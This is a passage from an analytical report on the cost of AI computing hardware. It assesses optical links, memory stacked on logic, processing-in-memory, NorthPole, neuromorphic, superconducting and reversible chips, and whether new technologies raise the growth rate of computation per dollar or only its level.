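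| Change in networking cost | Fall in cluster cost | Gain per dollar | Years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halved | 7.5–9% | 1.08- to 1.10-fold | 0.3 |
| Cut to a tenth | 13.5–16% | 1.16- to 1.19-fold | 0.5–0.6 |
| Free | 15–18% | 1.18- to 1.22-fold | 0.6–0.7 |

Optics alone can't reach the table's lower rows. Pluggable modules account for about 60% of the network's cost, so making them free would save 9% of the cluster's cost. For one 144-port Nvidia switch, the co-packaged optics and lasers that replace these modules cost about $35,000 to $40,000 to buy or make, roughly half the modules' $72,000 price. If Nvidia adds a 60% gross margin, the customer pays $80,000 to $90,000, more than the modules cost.

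Patel and colleagues expect a full switch to co-packaged optics to cut networking cost by 31%, and put the saving for the whole cluster at 3%. (A fall of 31% in a 15% share would be nearer 5%.) The saving rises to 7% if the new switches also let the owner remove a layer of the network. A network with L layers of switches that have k ports each can connect at most

2 × (k ÷ 2)^L

chips. With 128 ports and two layers, that is 8,192. With 512 ports it is 131,072, so a cluster of 100,000 GPUs can do without a third layer. This part of the saving doesn't strictly depend on light, because designers can also raise the number of ports on conventional switches. Nvidia's 144-port optical switch has a conventional sibling with just as many.

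Saving energy would lower costs even less. Networking draws about 9% of the cluster's power, so cutting that to a tenth would reduce the cluster's power use by about 8%. Since electricity is about 7% of the cost of a data centre, the cost of computing would fall by roughly half a per cent. An owner who can't get a bigger grid connection would gain more, because the freed power could run up to 9% more GPUs.

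### Joining more processors

Patel and colleagues see the main opportunity for optics inside the rack, where each Blackwell GPU exchanges data with its neighbours nine times as fast as with the rest of the cluster. Copper links reach only two metres, which limits a group of GPUs connected at this speed to one or two racks. Nvidia has responded by fitting more GPUs into each rack, from 72 today to a planned 144, which makes the racks hard to cool and build. Optical links would let a group span many racks.

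Larger groups of chips help most with sparse models, because 72 chips can hold more experts than eight can and pool enough users to keep each expert busy. Patel and colleagues credit Nvidia's move from eight GPUs to 72 with an "immense performance boost". The chips themselves changed in the same generation, so it is hard to say how much of the boost came from the larger group, or how much an even larger one would add.

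Pluggable modules would be far too expensive for this purpose. Matching NVLink's 7.2 Tbit/s would take four and a half 1.6-terabit modules at each end, at about 1,000 dollars apiece. The modules would cost about 9,000 dollars per GPU, a quarter of the roughly 36,000 dollars that a GB200 costs on Epoch AI's figures. They would also use about 300 watts per GPU, which co-packaged optics would reduce to about 80 watts, close to what copper uses. Optical links therefore add to the price of each GPU, and they lower the cost of computing only if the larger group gets enough extra work out of the chips to cover that added price.

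### Sharing memory over light

The boldest proposals move memory away from the processor. Celestial AI, an American company, has designed a box that holds 16 of its chips, each with 72 GB of HBM and some ordinary DRAM, and connects them by fibre to 16 processors, any of which can read any part of the memory. Ayar Labs, a rival, offers a small optical chip that customers could package with memory as well as with processors or switches.

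Celestial AI's box gives each processor 7.2 Tbit/s, or 0.9 trillion bytes per second, compared with 8 trillion from a B200's own HBM. That is too slow to replace HBM for generating text, but it suits data that a processor needs only now and then, such as the stored cache of an earlier conversation. The 1.3 GB cache for a 4,096-token conversation would arrive in about 1.5 milliseconds, whereas the eight-GPU server in the earlier example needs at least 72 milliseconds to compute it again. But an ordinary network link at 100 GB per second would deliver the cache in 13 milliseconds, so most of the time saving is available without new optics. A second generation of Celestial AI's optical chip should carry 64 Tbit/s, which would match the bandwidth of the B200's HBM.

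Optical links can't make the memory itself cheaper. A distant stack needs the same cells, which respond no faster and still take about 7 pJ per bit to read, plus the energy for the link. Distance also adds delay. Light travels about 20 centimetres through fibre per nanosecond, so a round trip to a box ten metres away takes 100 nanoseconds, as long as a slow HBM access. Lightmatter itself describes a scalable replacement for DRAM as an unresolved problem. Optical links also can't relieve the HBM shortage, which Patel and Singh, citing the International Energy Agency, expect to last until at least the end of 2027.

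Supporters of pooling reply that much HBM sits idle, because every chip carries a fixed amount whatever its current job needs. No published measurement seems to show how much a shared pool would recover, but the earlier example gives a rough idea. With 256 users, the server fills 484 of its 640 GB. Sharing the spare 24% with other servers would cut the cost of the chips' components by 15%, since HBM makes up 63% of that cost. But text generation uses all of the memory's bandwidth even when some of the capacity is empty, so a server that gave up a quarter of its stacks would also generate text a quarter more slowly.

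Pooling looks better when servers do different jobs. While reading a prompt, the same server uses its memory bandwidth only about 7% of the time. If half of an operator's servers were reading prompts and the other half generating text, average use would be about 54%. Perfect sharing could then remove 46% of the HBM and cut component costs by 29%, a 1.4-fold gain, equal to a little over a year of progress. These savings are an upper limit, because they assume that optical links are free and as fast as HBM, and that the servers never all hit peak demand at once. An operator could get much of this saving without pooling by buying chips with less memory for the servers that read prompts.

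Optics might do more by letting each GPU connect to more memory than fits at the chip's edge. With 256 users, the example server spends about three quarters of its time waiting for memory. If each GPU could use twice as many HBM stacks, the server would generate text twice as fast and its components would cost 63% more, so it would generate 1.2 times as much text per dollar of components. If chips are half the cost of a data centre and their price rises in step with the cost of their components, the whole data centre would generate about 1.5 times as much text per dollar, a gain equal to a year and a half of progress. These figures apply only to text generation and leave out the cost of the optics. While HBM is scarce, using more of it per GPU would also mean making fewer GPUs, without adding to the world's supply of memory bandwidth.

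### Why optical computing firms sell links

Lightmatter was founded in 2017 to calculate with light. According to the company's *Building What Comes Next*, it unveiled Passage in 2021 and decided to fix the links between chips before returning to computation. It plans near-packaged optics for 2026, co-packaged optics for 2027, optical slabs under processors from 2028, and optical computing from 2030.

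Optical links are a much easier product than optical processors. An 8-bit optical processor has to distinguish 256 levels of brightness, while a link needs only two or four. By the converter formula in the earlier section, an 8-bit converter uses 64 times as much power as one that handles four levels at the same speed. A link also leaves the customer's chips and software unchanged, and it competes with pluggable modules, which customers already buy in bulk. A cluster of 18,000 GPUs contains about 46,000 of them.

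Splitting Infinity's *Semiconductors will see an end of history (eventually)* calls firms' move from building optical computers to building optical links "not a promising sign" for optical computing, but expresses hope that links will give the technology a foothold. The move is good evidence that these firms see few buyers for optical arithmetic in the next few years, but weaker evidence about what is physically possible. Mass production of links could help optical processors later, since both need cheap lasers, modulators and ways to bond optical chips to electronic ones.

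The links closest to the processor are still prototypes or early products. In October 2026 Lightmatter (2026) showed a switch built to test whether it can be manufactured, and a tray of four processors joined by co-packaged optics, which it called a proof of concept. Ayar Labs (2026) has demonstrated more than 100 Tbit/s per processor, and raised 650 million dollars in 2026, according to Semiconductor Today's *Ayar Labs expands 2026 funding to $650m*. In December Ayar Labs and the chip designer MediaTek sent a new set of optical chips to be made, but customers have not yet received samples. Nvidia has used co-packaged optics first in the switches between racks, and Patel and colleagues don't expect the technology to replace copper inside the rack before the Feynman generation, which follows Rubin.

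The chipmaker Marvell completed its purchase of Celestial AI in February 2026 for about 3.25 billion dollars in cash and shares, the price given in Optics & Photonics News' *Marvell looks to acquire Celestial AI*. In November it agreed to buy Lumentum, which makes lasers and other optical parts, for 115 billion dollars. Yet Marvell's revenue from optical links inside AI machines is "effectively zero" this fiscal year, according to MarketBeat's *What Marvell Technology (MRVL) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call*. Marvell expects these sales to pass a rate of one billion dollars a year by the end of its next fiscal year, around January 2028. One billion dollars is about a fiftieth of what the four largest designers of AI chips spent on components in 2025.

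## Could other devices do what optics has not?

The alternative closest to production is stacking memory on top of the logic. This directly addresses the memory wall and might roughly double the text a server generates per dollar. Doing arithmetic inside the memory chips could bring a similar gain, but programmers have found such chips hard to use. Brain-inspired, superconducting and reversible chips would mainly save electricity, which is only about 7% of the cost of a data centre. Nobody has run a frontier language model on any of these three.

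### Memory on top of the logic

Memory placed on top of the logic, instead of along its edges, could connect straight down from any point on its surface. Manufacturers can make these connections by hybrid bonding, which fuses copper contacts on the faces of two pieces of silicon. According to *A Full-Stack Performance Evaluation Infrastructure for 3D-DRAM-based LLM Accelerators* (2026), the contacts can sit 3 micrometres apart, or 110,000 per square millimetre, and provide about ten times HBM's bandwidth for the same area. Moving a bit takes 0.66 to 0.88 pJ, 77–83% less energy than with HBM.

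The energy saving alone would reduce a data centre's cost by less than 1%. Olgun and colleagues measured HBM drawing up to 248 of an H200's 700 watts, so cutting HBM's power by 80% would lower the chip's power by up to 28%. GPUs use about 40% of a data centre's power, and electricity is 7% of its cost.

The bandwidth matters more. In the earlier example of eight H100s generating text for 256 users, each step took 22.8 milliseconds, of which 18.0 went to memory reads and about 4.8 to exchanges between the chips. The arithmetic took only 4.5 milliseconds and could overlap with the memory reads. With ten times the memory bandwidth, the reads would take less time than the arithmetic, a step would take about 9.3 milliseconds, and the server would generate text 2.5 times as fast.

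Heat would reduce this gain, because the processor and the memory would have to shed their heat through each other. The Belgian research centre imec simulated HBM stacks on top of a GPU and found that the GPU would reach 142°C without countermeasures. Merging memory layers, cooling the package from both sides and slowing the GPU lowered the peak to 71°C. In Silicon Semiconductor's *Imec mitigates thermal bottleneck in 3D HBM on GPU architectures*, imec's James Myers says that halving the GPU's clock frequency alone cut the peak from 120°C to below 100°C, a key target for the memory, but slowed training by 28%. In the example, halving the clock frequency would double the arithmetic time to 9.0 milliseconds and reduce the gain to 1.7-fold.

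A gain of 1.7- to 2.5-fold equals about two to three years of progress at Cotra's rate. It applies only to generating text, and it assumes stacked memory costs no more per gigabyte than HBM. Arithmetic speed usually limits training, so a slower clock would make training computation more expensive. Myers says the stacked package still does more work for its size than today's side-by-side layout. But packaging is only about 15% of the cost of a chip's components, so even eliminating that cost would not make up for a 28% slowdown.

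Nvidia is starting with a smaller step, a custom memory called NVHBM that moves the circuits controlling the memory from the processor into the bottom layer of the HBM stack. Nvidia advertises up to 30% more bandwidth than standard next-generation HBM, up to 15% lower memory power, and up to 25% more room for arithmetic on the processor. In the example, 30% more bandwidth would generate about 1.2 times as much text. Few companies can buy the memory so far, and the one named customer has not said which chip will use it (Amir, 2026, *Nvidia unveils custom high-bandwidth memory promising higher bandwidth and lower power use*). Nvidia plans to use custom HBM and three-dimensional stacking in its Feynman chips in 2028 (TweakTown, 2026, *NVIDIA updates roadmap, with new details on its next-gen GPU 'Feynman'*), though that stacking could put logic on logic rather than memory on logic.

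Another proposal would replace part of the HBM with flash, the memory in phones and memory cards. Ma and Patterson estimate that a stack of flash chips could hold 512 GB, compared with 48 GB for an HBM4 stack. They estimate that it would read data at the same speed and use up to twice the power. Flash takes microseconds to respond and wears out when it is rewritten often, so it could hold a model's parameters but not the KV cache. In the example, the parameters fill 140 of the 484 GB in use. Moving them to flash would save at most 18% of the component cost, before counting the cost of the flash. The saving would be greater for large sparse models because they have more parameters to store.

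### Arithmetic inside the memory chip

A DRAM chip contains many banks of memory cells that could all supply data at once, but its external connections can carry only a fraction of that data. Processing-in-memory puts small arithmetic circuits beside the banks. In Samsung's version, the circuits can read 4.92 trillion bytes per second, four times what passes through the external connections, according to Patel and Singh. SK Hynix's version performs 1 trillion FLOP per second and reads 1 trillion bytes per second.

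That is one FLOP for each byte, compared with about 295 on an H100. It is the ratio needed to generate text for a single user, because the chip performs two FLOP with each two-byte parameter. With 256 users, however, each byte of parameters requires 256 FLOP, which is more than the memory chip can perform. Each user has a separate KV cache, so the server does little arithmetic per byte of cache regardless of the number of users. Researchers therefore use the GPU for computation with the parameters and the memory for attention. Patel and Singh report that one such design, AttAcc, runs a model with 175 billion parameters up to 2.81 times as fast as a conventional system with the same memory capacity.

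The gain in the worked example is smaller. The caches make up 344 of the 484 GB. At four times the usual bandwidth, the memory would process them in 3.2 milliseconds, and the GPUs would need another 5.2 milliseconds to read the parameters. Including the exchanges between chips, a step would take about 13.2 milliseconds instead of 22.8, a 1.7-fold gain. HBM is 63% of the component cost, so this gain would vanish if memory with built-in arithmetic cost a little over twice as much per gigabyte.

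It could well cost that much, because arithmetic circuits take up room that would otherwise hold data and few suppliers make such chips. Ma and Patterson see software as a bigger obstacle. Each bank holds only 32 to 64 MB, so programmers would have to cut Llama 3 70B, which takes up 140 GB, into 2,200 to 4,400 pieces that rarely need to exchange data. If the logic sat on a separate chip next to the memory, the pieces could be 16 to 32 GB. Ma and Patterson expect that arrangement to win in data centres, although it provides less bandwidth per watt.

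Patel and Singh are more hopeful about computing in or near memory. They call it one of the most promising near-term responses to the memory wall, as a complement to GPUs, and note that Samsung's chip runs ordinary AI programs without changes. But the demonstrations have been small. SK Hynix's prototype generates about 330 tokens per second for one user of a model with 6.7 billion parameters. A single H100 could in theory reach 250, and it could serve many other users at the same time.

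An analogue version would use the memory cells to multiply. Each cell stores a parameter as its electrical conductance, and the chip applies the input as a voltage. The current through the cell is the product of the two, and currents that meet on one wire add up. For instance, 0.2 volts across 5 microsiemens and 0.1 volts across 3 microsiemens give 1.0 + 0.3 = 1.3 microamps. The chip doesn't have to fetch the parameters, but it needs the same costly converters as an optical processor.

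Suitable cells include memristors, whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through them, and magnetic cells, which keep their state without power. In *The physics of novel computation*, Perkowitz describes how Shahar Kvatinsky and colleagues showed in 2026 that small magnetic memories can perform logical operations. He adds that engineers still have to reduce noise and learn to make such memories at scale. A language model adds to its KV cache with every token, so either the cells would need constant rewriting or the cache would have to stay in ordinary memory.

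### IBM's NorthPole

The best measurements of a chip that keeps memory and arithmetic together come from NorthPole, a fully digital research prototype from IBM. Each of its 256 cores has a multiplier and 0.75 megabytes of memory, and the chip runs models without DRAM. Together, the cores read 13 trillion bytes per second, about four times as much as an H100 reads from HBM.

In *Breakthrough low-latency, high-energy-efficiency LLM inference performance using NorthPole*, Appuswamy, Debole and colleagues (2024) ran a 3-billion-parameter language model on 16 NorthPole cards and on several Nvidia GPUs. Their main result is that NorthPole generated 72.7 times as many tokens per joule as an H100.

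| Chip | Users at once | Tokens per second, per card | Time per token for each user | Tokens per joule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NorthPole (16 cards) | 28 | 1,772 | 1.0 ms | 42.2 |
| H100 | 1 | 406 | 2.5 ms | 0.58 |
| H100 | 16 | 3,347 | 4.8 ms | 4.78 |
| L4, a small low-power GPU | 64 | 1,381 | 46 ms | 19.2 |

The 72.7-fold figure compares NorthPole with an H100 serving one user, which is when a GPU is least efficient. With 16 users on the H100, the advantage falls to 8.8-fold, and against the L4 it is 2.2-fold. NorthPole also used 4-bit arithmetic, while the GPUs used 16-bit because suitable software didn't exist. The team measured NorthPole's power but assigned each GPU a fixed figure (700 watts for the H100) regardless of load, which probably makes the lightly loaded GPUs look less efficient than they are.

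NorthPole might still be competitive on cost for a model this small. The H100 generated 1.9 times as many tokens per card, so if an H100 costs 26,000 dollars, a NorthPole card would be better value at any price below about 14,000 dollars. Such a price is plausible because the chip is made on an old 12-nanometre process and has no HBM.

The advantage disappears with larger models. DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration*, needed 84 cards to run a model with 8 billion parameters. Together the cards generated 10,341 tokens per second for 28 users, or 123 per card, a fourteenth of the earlier rate. The system drew 10 kilowatts, including its servers. By the formula used earlier, one H100 serving as many users as it can could in theory generate about 8,000 tokens per second with a model of this size. Even if H100s reached only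 a third of that, four of them would match the 84 cards and draw less than 3 kilowatts, not counting their servers. But each user would get text far more slowly than the roughly 360 tokens per second that NorthPole delivers.

Memory capacity is the obstacle, as it is for the chips from Groq and Cerebras. A full rack of 288 cards reads its memory as fast as about 1,100 H100s do, but it holds only 65 GB, less than a single H100. When DeBole and colleagues doubled the length of the conversations, they had to halve the number of users. A model with 120 billion parameters would need 440 cards in two racks. The team aims the system at companies that run small models in air-cooled data centres, where its low power use and fast answers matter most.

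### Brain-inspired chips

Neuromorphic chips imitate the way neurons communicate. An artificial neuron adds up the pulses, or spikes, it receives and sends out its own spike when the total passes a threshold. Inactive neurons use almost no energy, and each neuron's data is stored in memory beside it. If only a few neurons are active at any moment, the chip skips most of the work that a GPU would do.

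Engineers have built large neuromorphic machines. According to Patel and Singh, Intel's Hala Point has 1.15 billion neurons on 1,152 Loihi 2 chips. China's Darwin Monkey has more than two billion neurons and 100 billion connections, and draws about 2,000 watts. But a Loihi 2 chip holds only 120 million connections, so the language model Llama 3 70B would need about 580 chips for its parameters alone.

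Spikes also represent numbers inefficiently. A neuron that expresses a value by how often it fires may need up to 255 time steps to convey an 8-bit number. Developers can avoid this by training a spiking model from scratch, but SpikeGPT, an early example, has at most 216 million parameters, about a three-hundredth as many as Llama 3 70B. Its developers reported about a fivefold energy saving on neuromorphic hardware. Perkowitz describes a 2025 result in which Loihi 2 had three times the throughput of a standard GPU and used half the energy. He doesn't name the GPU or the model, and the NorthPole tests show how much such ratios depend on both.

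A fivefold energy saving would cut the cost of a data centre by less than 6% even if the new chips cost no more than GPUs. Patel and Singh expect neuromorphic chips to run small models on portable devices, where energy matters more than price.

### Cold chips, noisy chips and quantum computers

In superconducting circuits, current flows without resistance, and a bit can be the direction in which a current circulates round a loop. Switching one takes very little energy, but the circuits work at about 4 kelvin, close to absolute zero. Thermodynamics sets the least power needed to pump heat from there to room temperature:

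(300 − 4) ÷ 4 = 74 watts per watt of heat removed

Real coolers need hundreds of watts, and Perkowitz concludes that this diminishes or wipes out the saving.

Suppose superconducting logic uses a thousandth of the energy of the H200's logic, which draws about 450 watts, and its cooler needs 300 watts for each watt of heat it removes. The chip would give off 0.45 watts and the cooler would draw about 135, saving 70% of the logic's power. The memory would have to stay outside the cooler, because removing the 248 watts that HBM gives off would take about 74 kilowatts. The total saving would then be little more than 1% of the cost of a data centre, before paying for the refrigerator. Splitting Infinity adds that superconducting components are larger than transistors, which makes them harder to produce cheaply.

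Probabilistic chips, also called thermodynamic chips, use noise to generate random samples. Their basic element flips at random between 0 and 1, with odds that depend on its neighbours. A network of these elements produces samples from a distribution that the designer sets, which a GPU would have to calculate step by step. Today's language models use very few random samples. Llama 3 70B performs about 140 billion FLOP per token and then makes one random choice, so a perfect source of random samples would save almost no computation. To benefit, developers would have to build models that consist mostly of sampling. Splitting Infinity also casts doubt on the hardware's reliability, because temperature changes and manufacturing variation disturb every analogue signal.

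Quantum computers don't make ordinary matrix multiplication cheaper. They are faster on certain problems because they make wrong answers cancel out, but multiplying two grids of known numbers offers little to cancel. The machine would still have to load every number in the matrices and read out every number in the result, and measuring a quantum bit yields only one ordinary bit. It also needs many spare quantum bits to correct errors, so each step costs far more than one on transistors.

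### Reversible computing and Landauer's limit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing information has an unavoidable cost. Erasing one bit releases at least

k × T × ln 2

of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature in kelvin. At room temperature, 300 kelvin, this is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. An H100 uses about 0.7 pJ for a 16-bit operation, roughly 240 million times as much, although one operation erases many bits.

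Ordinary logic routinely erases information. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both of its inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs, and the gate doesn't record which. A reversible gate keeps enough extra outputs to recover its inputs. It also charges and drains its wires gradually, so that most of the energy can flow back to the power supply instead of turning into heat. A computer built from such gates has no fixed minimum energy per operation.

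Reversible chips save energy by running slowly. If a circuit takes ten times as long to charge a wire, it wastes about a tenth as much energy, but it also does a tenth of the work. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, put the price of an H100 at 30,000 dollars and its electricity over five years at about 3,000. Ten slow reversible chips at the same price would cost 300,000 dollars and use about 300 dollars of electricity for the same work, making computation about nine times as expensive. Reversible chips could pay off only if chips became very cheap or energy very expensive, and *Splitting Infinity* suggests space as one such place. They would also need a new design, since signals arriving at slightly different times would spoil the energy recovery.

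### How much better can ordinary transistors get?

Landauer's limit is far below what ordinary chips could reach, because a transistor needs extra energy to hold a bit reliably and the wires need charging too. Ho and colleagues estimated a more realistic limit, for conventional chips only:

energy per operation = energy per switch × switches + capacitance per metre × wire length × wires × voltage²

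They gave each quantity a range. A minimal 4-bit multiplier has about 300 transistors, of which perhaps a tenth switch at a time, so the low end is 30 switches. Control circuits and other overheads could raise the number about tenfold. If nearly all the transistors switched each time, it would rise another tenfold, to 3,000.

| Quantity | Most favourable | Least favourable |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ J | 10⁻¹⁸ J |
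| Switches, and wires charged, per 4-bit operation | 30 | 3,000 |
| Wire capacitance per metre | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ F | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ F |
| Length of each wire | 12.5 nm | 190 nm |
| Voltage | 0.1 V | 0.6 V |

Ho and colleagues drew many random combinations from these ranges. Their central estimate is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. They assume a 16-bit operation takes 16 times as much energy, so this equals 2.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per joule, or 207 times the H100's efficiency. One standard deviation is a factor of five, so a reasonable range is roughly 40 to 1,000 times the H100's efficiency.

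Nvidia's B200 has already achieved some of the possible gain in efficiency, which leaves about a 130-fold improvement, or seven doublings. Efficiency has doubled about every 2.7 years, and at that pace the remaining gain would take another 19 years.

The central estimate assumes progress that the chip industry doesn't yet expect. The least favourable wire length and voltage in the table come from the industry's roadmap for 2037. Those values, combined with today's wire capacitance and a mid-range 300 wires per operation, give a limit of only about 11 times the H100's efficiency. The estimate also leaves out the energy used to fetch data from HBM, which is already a large part of a chip's power.

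### Why a limit on energy is not a limit on cost

Electricity is a small part of the cost of computation, so energy efficiency and price can change separately. By Ho and colleagues' figures, making chips 207 times more energy-efficient without changing their price would save the buyer about 9%. If efficiency stopped improving but chips became almost free, a FLOP would still become 11 times cheaper. Cheaper manufacturing, lower margins and longer-lived chips could all help lower the cost of a FLOP without any change in the underlying physics.

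The energy limit matters in the long run because, once chips are cheap enough, electricity becomes the main cost of computing. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a dollar buys 36 million joules. At the central estimate, that is enough for 10²² 16-bit operations, about 2,700 times what Cotra assumed a dollar would buy in 2025. Her forecast allowed for about a million-fold gain before progress levelled off. Even with 4-bit numbers throughout, conventional transistors would fall about 20 times short of that. Closing the gap would take much cheaper electricity or a device that Ho and colleagues left out of their estimate, such as a reversible or analogue chip.

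## Would a jump change the growth rate or only the level?

Most of the gains from specialised chips, optics and new memory would come only once. Each would bring prices down to a level they would otherwise have reached some years later, and prices would then fall at the same pace as before. The pace would change only if the new technology kept improving faster than the one it replaced, as electronics did after replacing mechanical calculators in the 1940s. Today the most likely source of a faster pace is AI that designs better chips, although so far AI has mostly shortened design time.

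### What a one-time gain is worth

Suppose cost-effectiveness grows by a fraction g each year, so that after t years it has multiplied by (1 + g)^t. A device that makes computing k times more cost-effective lifts the whole curve by a factor of k. That is the same as moving the curve forward by s years, where (1 + g)^s = k. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

s = ln k ÷ ln(1 + g)

At 49% a year, a tenfold gain equals 5.8 years of growth (ln 10 ÷ ln 1.49). The table uses three annual rates: 49%, which is Epoch AI's estimate for recent AI chips; 37%, its earlier estimate; and 10%, which is roughly what better manufacturing alone has contributed.

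| One-time gain | Years gained at 49% a year | At 37% | At 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2-fold | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.9 |
| 2-fold | 1.7 | 2.2 | 7.3 |
| 10-fold | 5.8 | 7.3 | 24 |
| 100-fold | 11.5 | 14.6 | 48 |

A tenfold gain equals about four times as many years of progress when computing improves by 10% a year as when it improves by 49%, because each year at 10% brings less improvement. The buyer gets the same tenfold improvement either way, and a slow trend continues at the same rate afterwards.

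Suppose growth drops from 37% to 10% a year and a tenfold gain arrives on the same day. Computing would stay cheaper than the old trend would have made it for

ln 10 ÷ (ln 1.37 − ln 1.10) = 10.5 years

After that, computation per dollar would fall further behind the old trend every year. After 20 years, a dollar would buy 67 times as much computation as at the start, compared with about 540 times under the old trend. A twofold gain would make up for the same slowdown for only about three years.

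The shift in an AI forecast is usually smaller than the table suggests, because higher spending and better algorithms also add to the computation available. Together with hardware gains, they have recently increased it 10.7-fold a year, according to Astral Codex Ten's review of Cotra's forecast. With 10.7 in place of 1 + g, a tenfold hardware gain brings any given amount of computation forward by about one year. The shift would be larger if spending stopped growing and algorithms improved more slowly.

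### Slow adoption looks like faster growth

Buyers don't replace all their chips at once. Suppose the underlying trend is 10% a year, and a device that is ten times as cost-effective takes another fifth of spending each year until it accounts for all spending. If w is the device's share of spending, the average dollar buys (1 − w) + 10w times as much as it would have without the device.

| Year | Share of spending on the new device | Growth in cost-effectiveness that year |
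|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 208% |
| 2 | 40% | 81% |
| 3 | 60% | 53% |
| 4 | 80% | 41% |
| 5 | 100% | 34% |
| 6 | 100% | 10% |

Growth would return to 10% in year six, but a forecaster who measured only years three to five would find average growth of 42% a year, which is normal for AI chips, and might well conclude that the slowdown had ended.

Something similar happened on a smaller scale when Nvidia's Blackwell replaced the H100. Growth in computing power per dollar rose sharply while buyers switched, then fell back to about 2% a quarter by the end of 2025.

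Much of the H100's lead over the P100 was probably also a one-time gain, since the lead came mostly from matrix multiplication circuits and shorter numbers.

The best way to check whether a new device has changed the growth rate is to compare it with its own previous generation instead of the device it replaced. If the second generation of optical processors improved on the first by no more than each GPU generation improves on the last, the switch to optics would have been a one-time gain, however large.

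### What a lasting change would take

A new technology would permanently speed up the fall in computing costs only if it kept improving faster than the old one for a long time and applied to most of the cost of computing.

Covering most of the cost is hard because a component that gets cheaper quickly soon makes up only a small share of the total. Suppose that each year one component of a chip halves in price while a dollar buys 10% more of everything else. The table starts from the late-2025 shares of component cost, 13% for logic and 63% for memory.

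| Component that halves in price every year | Growth in year 1 | Year 5 | Year 10 | Eventual lead over a 10% trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 17% | 11% | 10% | 1.15-fold |
| Memory | 54% | 17% | 10% | 2.7-fold |

Even with memory, overall growth is back at 10% within a decade, because by then nearly all the money is spent on the other parts. So a lasting change in the growth rate of one component produces only a one-time gain for the whole machine. This is Amdahl's law applied over time. Designers can postpone the effect by using more of whatever has become cheap, as they did with transistors, but only if the extra parts do useful work.

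TPUs and GPUs depend on the same advances in manufacturing and the same high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so after a buyer switches from GPUs to TPUs, the two improve at nearly the same rate. Bitcoin mining is the extreme example, because nearly all progress after the switch to dedicated chips came from better transistors.

An optical processor could improve by handling larger matrices. Going from Lightmatter's 128 by 128 cores to the 10,000 by 10,000 machine that McMahon imagines would give about 78 times as much arithmetic per conversion. Further gains are hard to foresee because optical parts can't shrink much below the wavelength of light. Converters are still improving, but only about as fast as digital chips have. Even an optical processor that improved much faster would replace only the matrix arithmetic, so the logic row of the table applies unless designers found a way to use far more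 arithmetic per byte of memory.

Optical links have the most room of the three to keep improving. Engineers can add colours of light and fibres, and Celestial AI plans to quadruple its bandwidth in one generation, while copper is close to its limit. But networking is only 15–18% of the cost of a cluster. Optical links might help more by protecting the existing trend. Network capacity has been growing more slowly than GPU speed, and if that continues, chips will spend more of their time idle. Useful computation per dollar would then grow more slowly than advertised computation per dollar. Faster links could prevent that even if they never raised the growth rate above its old value.

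### The case that new technologies speed up the trend

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, made the best-known argument on the other side. He plotted the speed per dollar of 49 machines from the twentieth century and found that the doubling time fell from three years between 1910 and 1950 to two years between 1950 and 1966, and to one year by the time he wrote. Integrated circuits were the fifth technology on his graph. When each technology ran "out of steam", the next took over at a faster pace. He expected three-dimensional circuits to come sixth and listed optical computing among the other candidates.

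He also proposed a mechanism. Computing power per dollar depends on what engineers know about building computers, and they learn faster when they have more computing power to work with. If V is computing power per dollar, W is knowledge and N is spending on computing, then

V is proportional to W, and W grows each year in proportion to N × V

With constant spending, this mechanism gives steady exponential growth. When spending rises, the growth rate rises in proportion, so the curve bends upwards. Spending on AI chips has risen enormously since 2010, but the growth rate of their price-performance has not trended upwards. That counts against the mechanism, though Kurzweil meant spending on all computing, which has risen less steeply.

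His dated forecasts are a more direct test. He expected 1,000 dollars to buy 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, his estimate for a human brain, by around 2023. In that year an H100 cost about 30,000 dollars and performed 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit numbers, or 6.7 × 10¹³ for 1,000 dollars. This is about 1/300 of his forecast. By the shift formula, the gap equals 14 years of growth at 49% a year or 18 years at 37%.

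Specialisation can't explain the miss, since Kurzweil had already allowed for it. He assumed that neural network calculations would be at least 100 times cheaper than ordinary ones. He treated this as a one-time gain, worth only about six years of progress because he believed that computing power per dollar doubled every year.

A more recent version of the argument fits a curve by eye to Kurzweil's graph, extended to 2023. The curve gives a doubling time of 0.93 years in 2023, shortening after that, and roughly a thousandfold improvement by 2030. On that curve, computing power per dollar should have risen about eightfold between early 2023 and late 2025, but Epoch AI's data for AI chips show a 2.5-fold rise. High margins could hide some progress, but if Nvidia gave up a 70% margin entirely, its prices would fall by a factor of 3.3, and it could make that cut only once.

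Supporters of the curve reply that any short period shows only one technology flattening out, and that the next will restore the trend. This claim is hard to test because any slow decade can be counted as the end of an S-curve, so the longer record is better evidence.

### What happened in the 1940s

Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, collected prices and speeds for 253 devices, from manual arithmetic to the computers of 2006. He grouped them into seven technologies (manual, mechanical, electromechanical, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and microprocessors) and estimated how fast the inflation-adjusted price of computing fell in each period. The table converts his rates into growth in computation per dollar.

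| Period | Growth per year | Doubling time | New technology in the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | over a century | Mechanical, electromechanical, relays, first vacuum tubes |
| 1945–1955 | 57% | 1.5 years | None, but vacuum tubes spread |
| 1955–1965 | 53% | 1.6 years | Transistors (1956) |
| 1965–1975 | 44% | 1.9 years | Microprocessors (1971) |
| 1975–1985 | 24% | 3.2 years | None |
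| 1985–1995 | 110% | 0.9 years | None |
| 1995–2006 | 84% | 1.1 years | None |

The break around 1944 is the strongest evidence that a new technology can raise the growth rate permanently. Nordhaus measured how quickly machines could add until about 1944 and used broader tests afterwards, but the break would show up in addition speed alone, because his measure of computer power grew at very nearly the same rate as addition speed from 1900 to 1978. He is less certain of the exact year, and data from before 1945 contain large errors.

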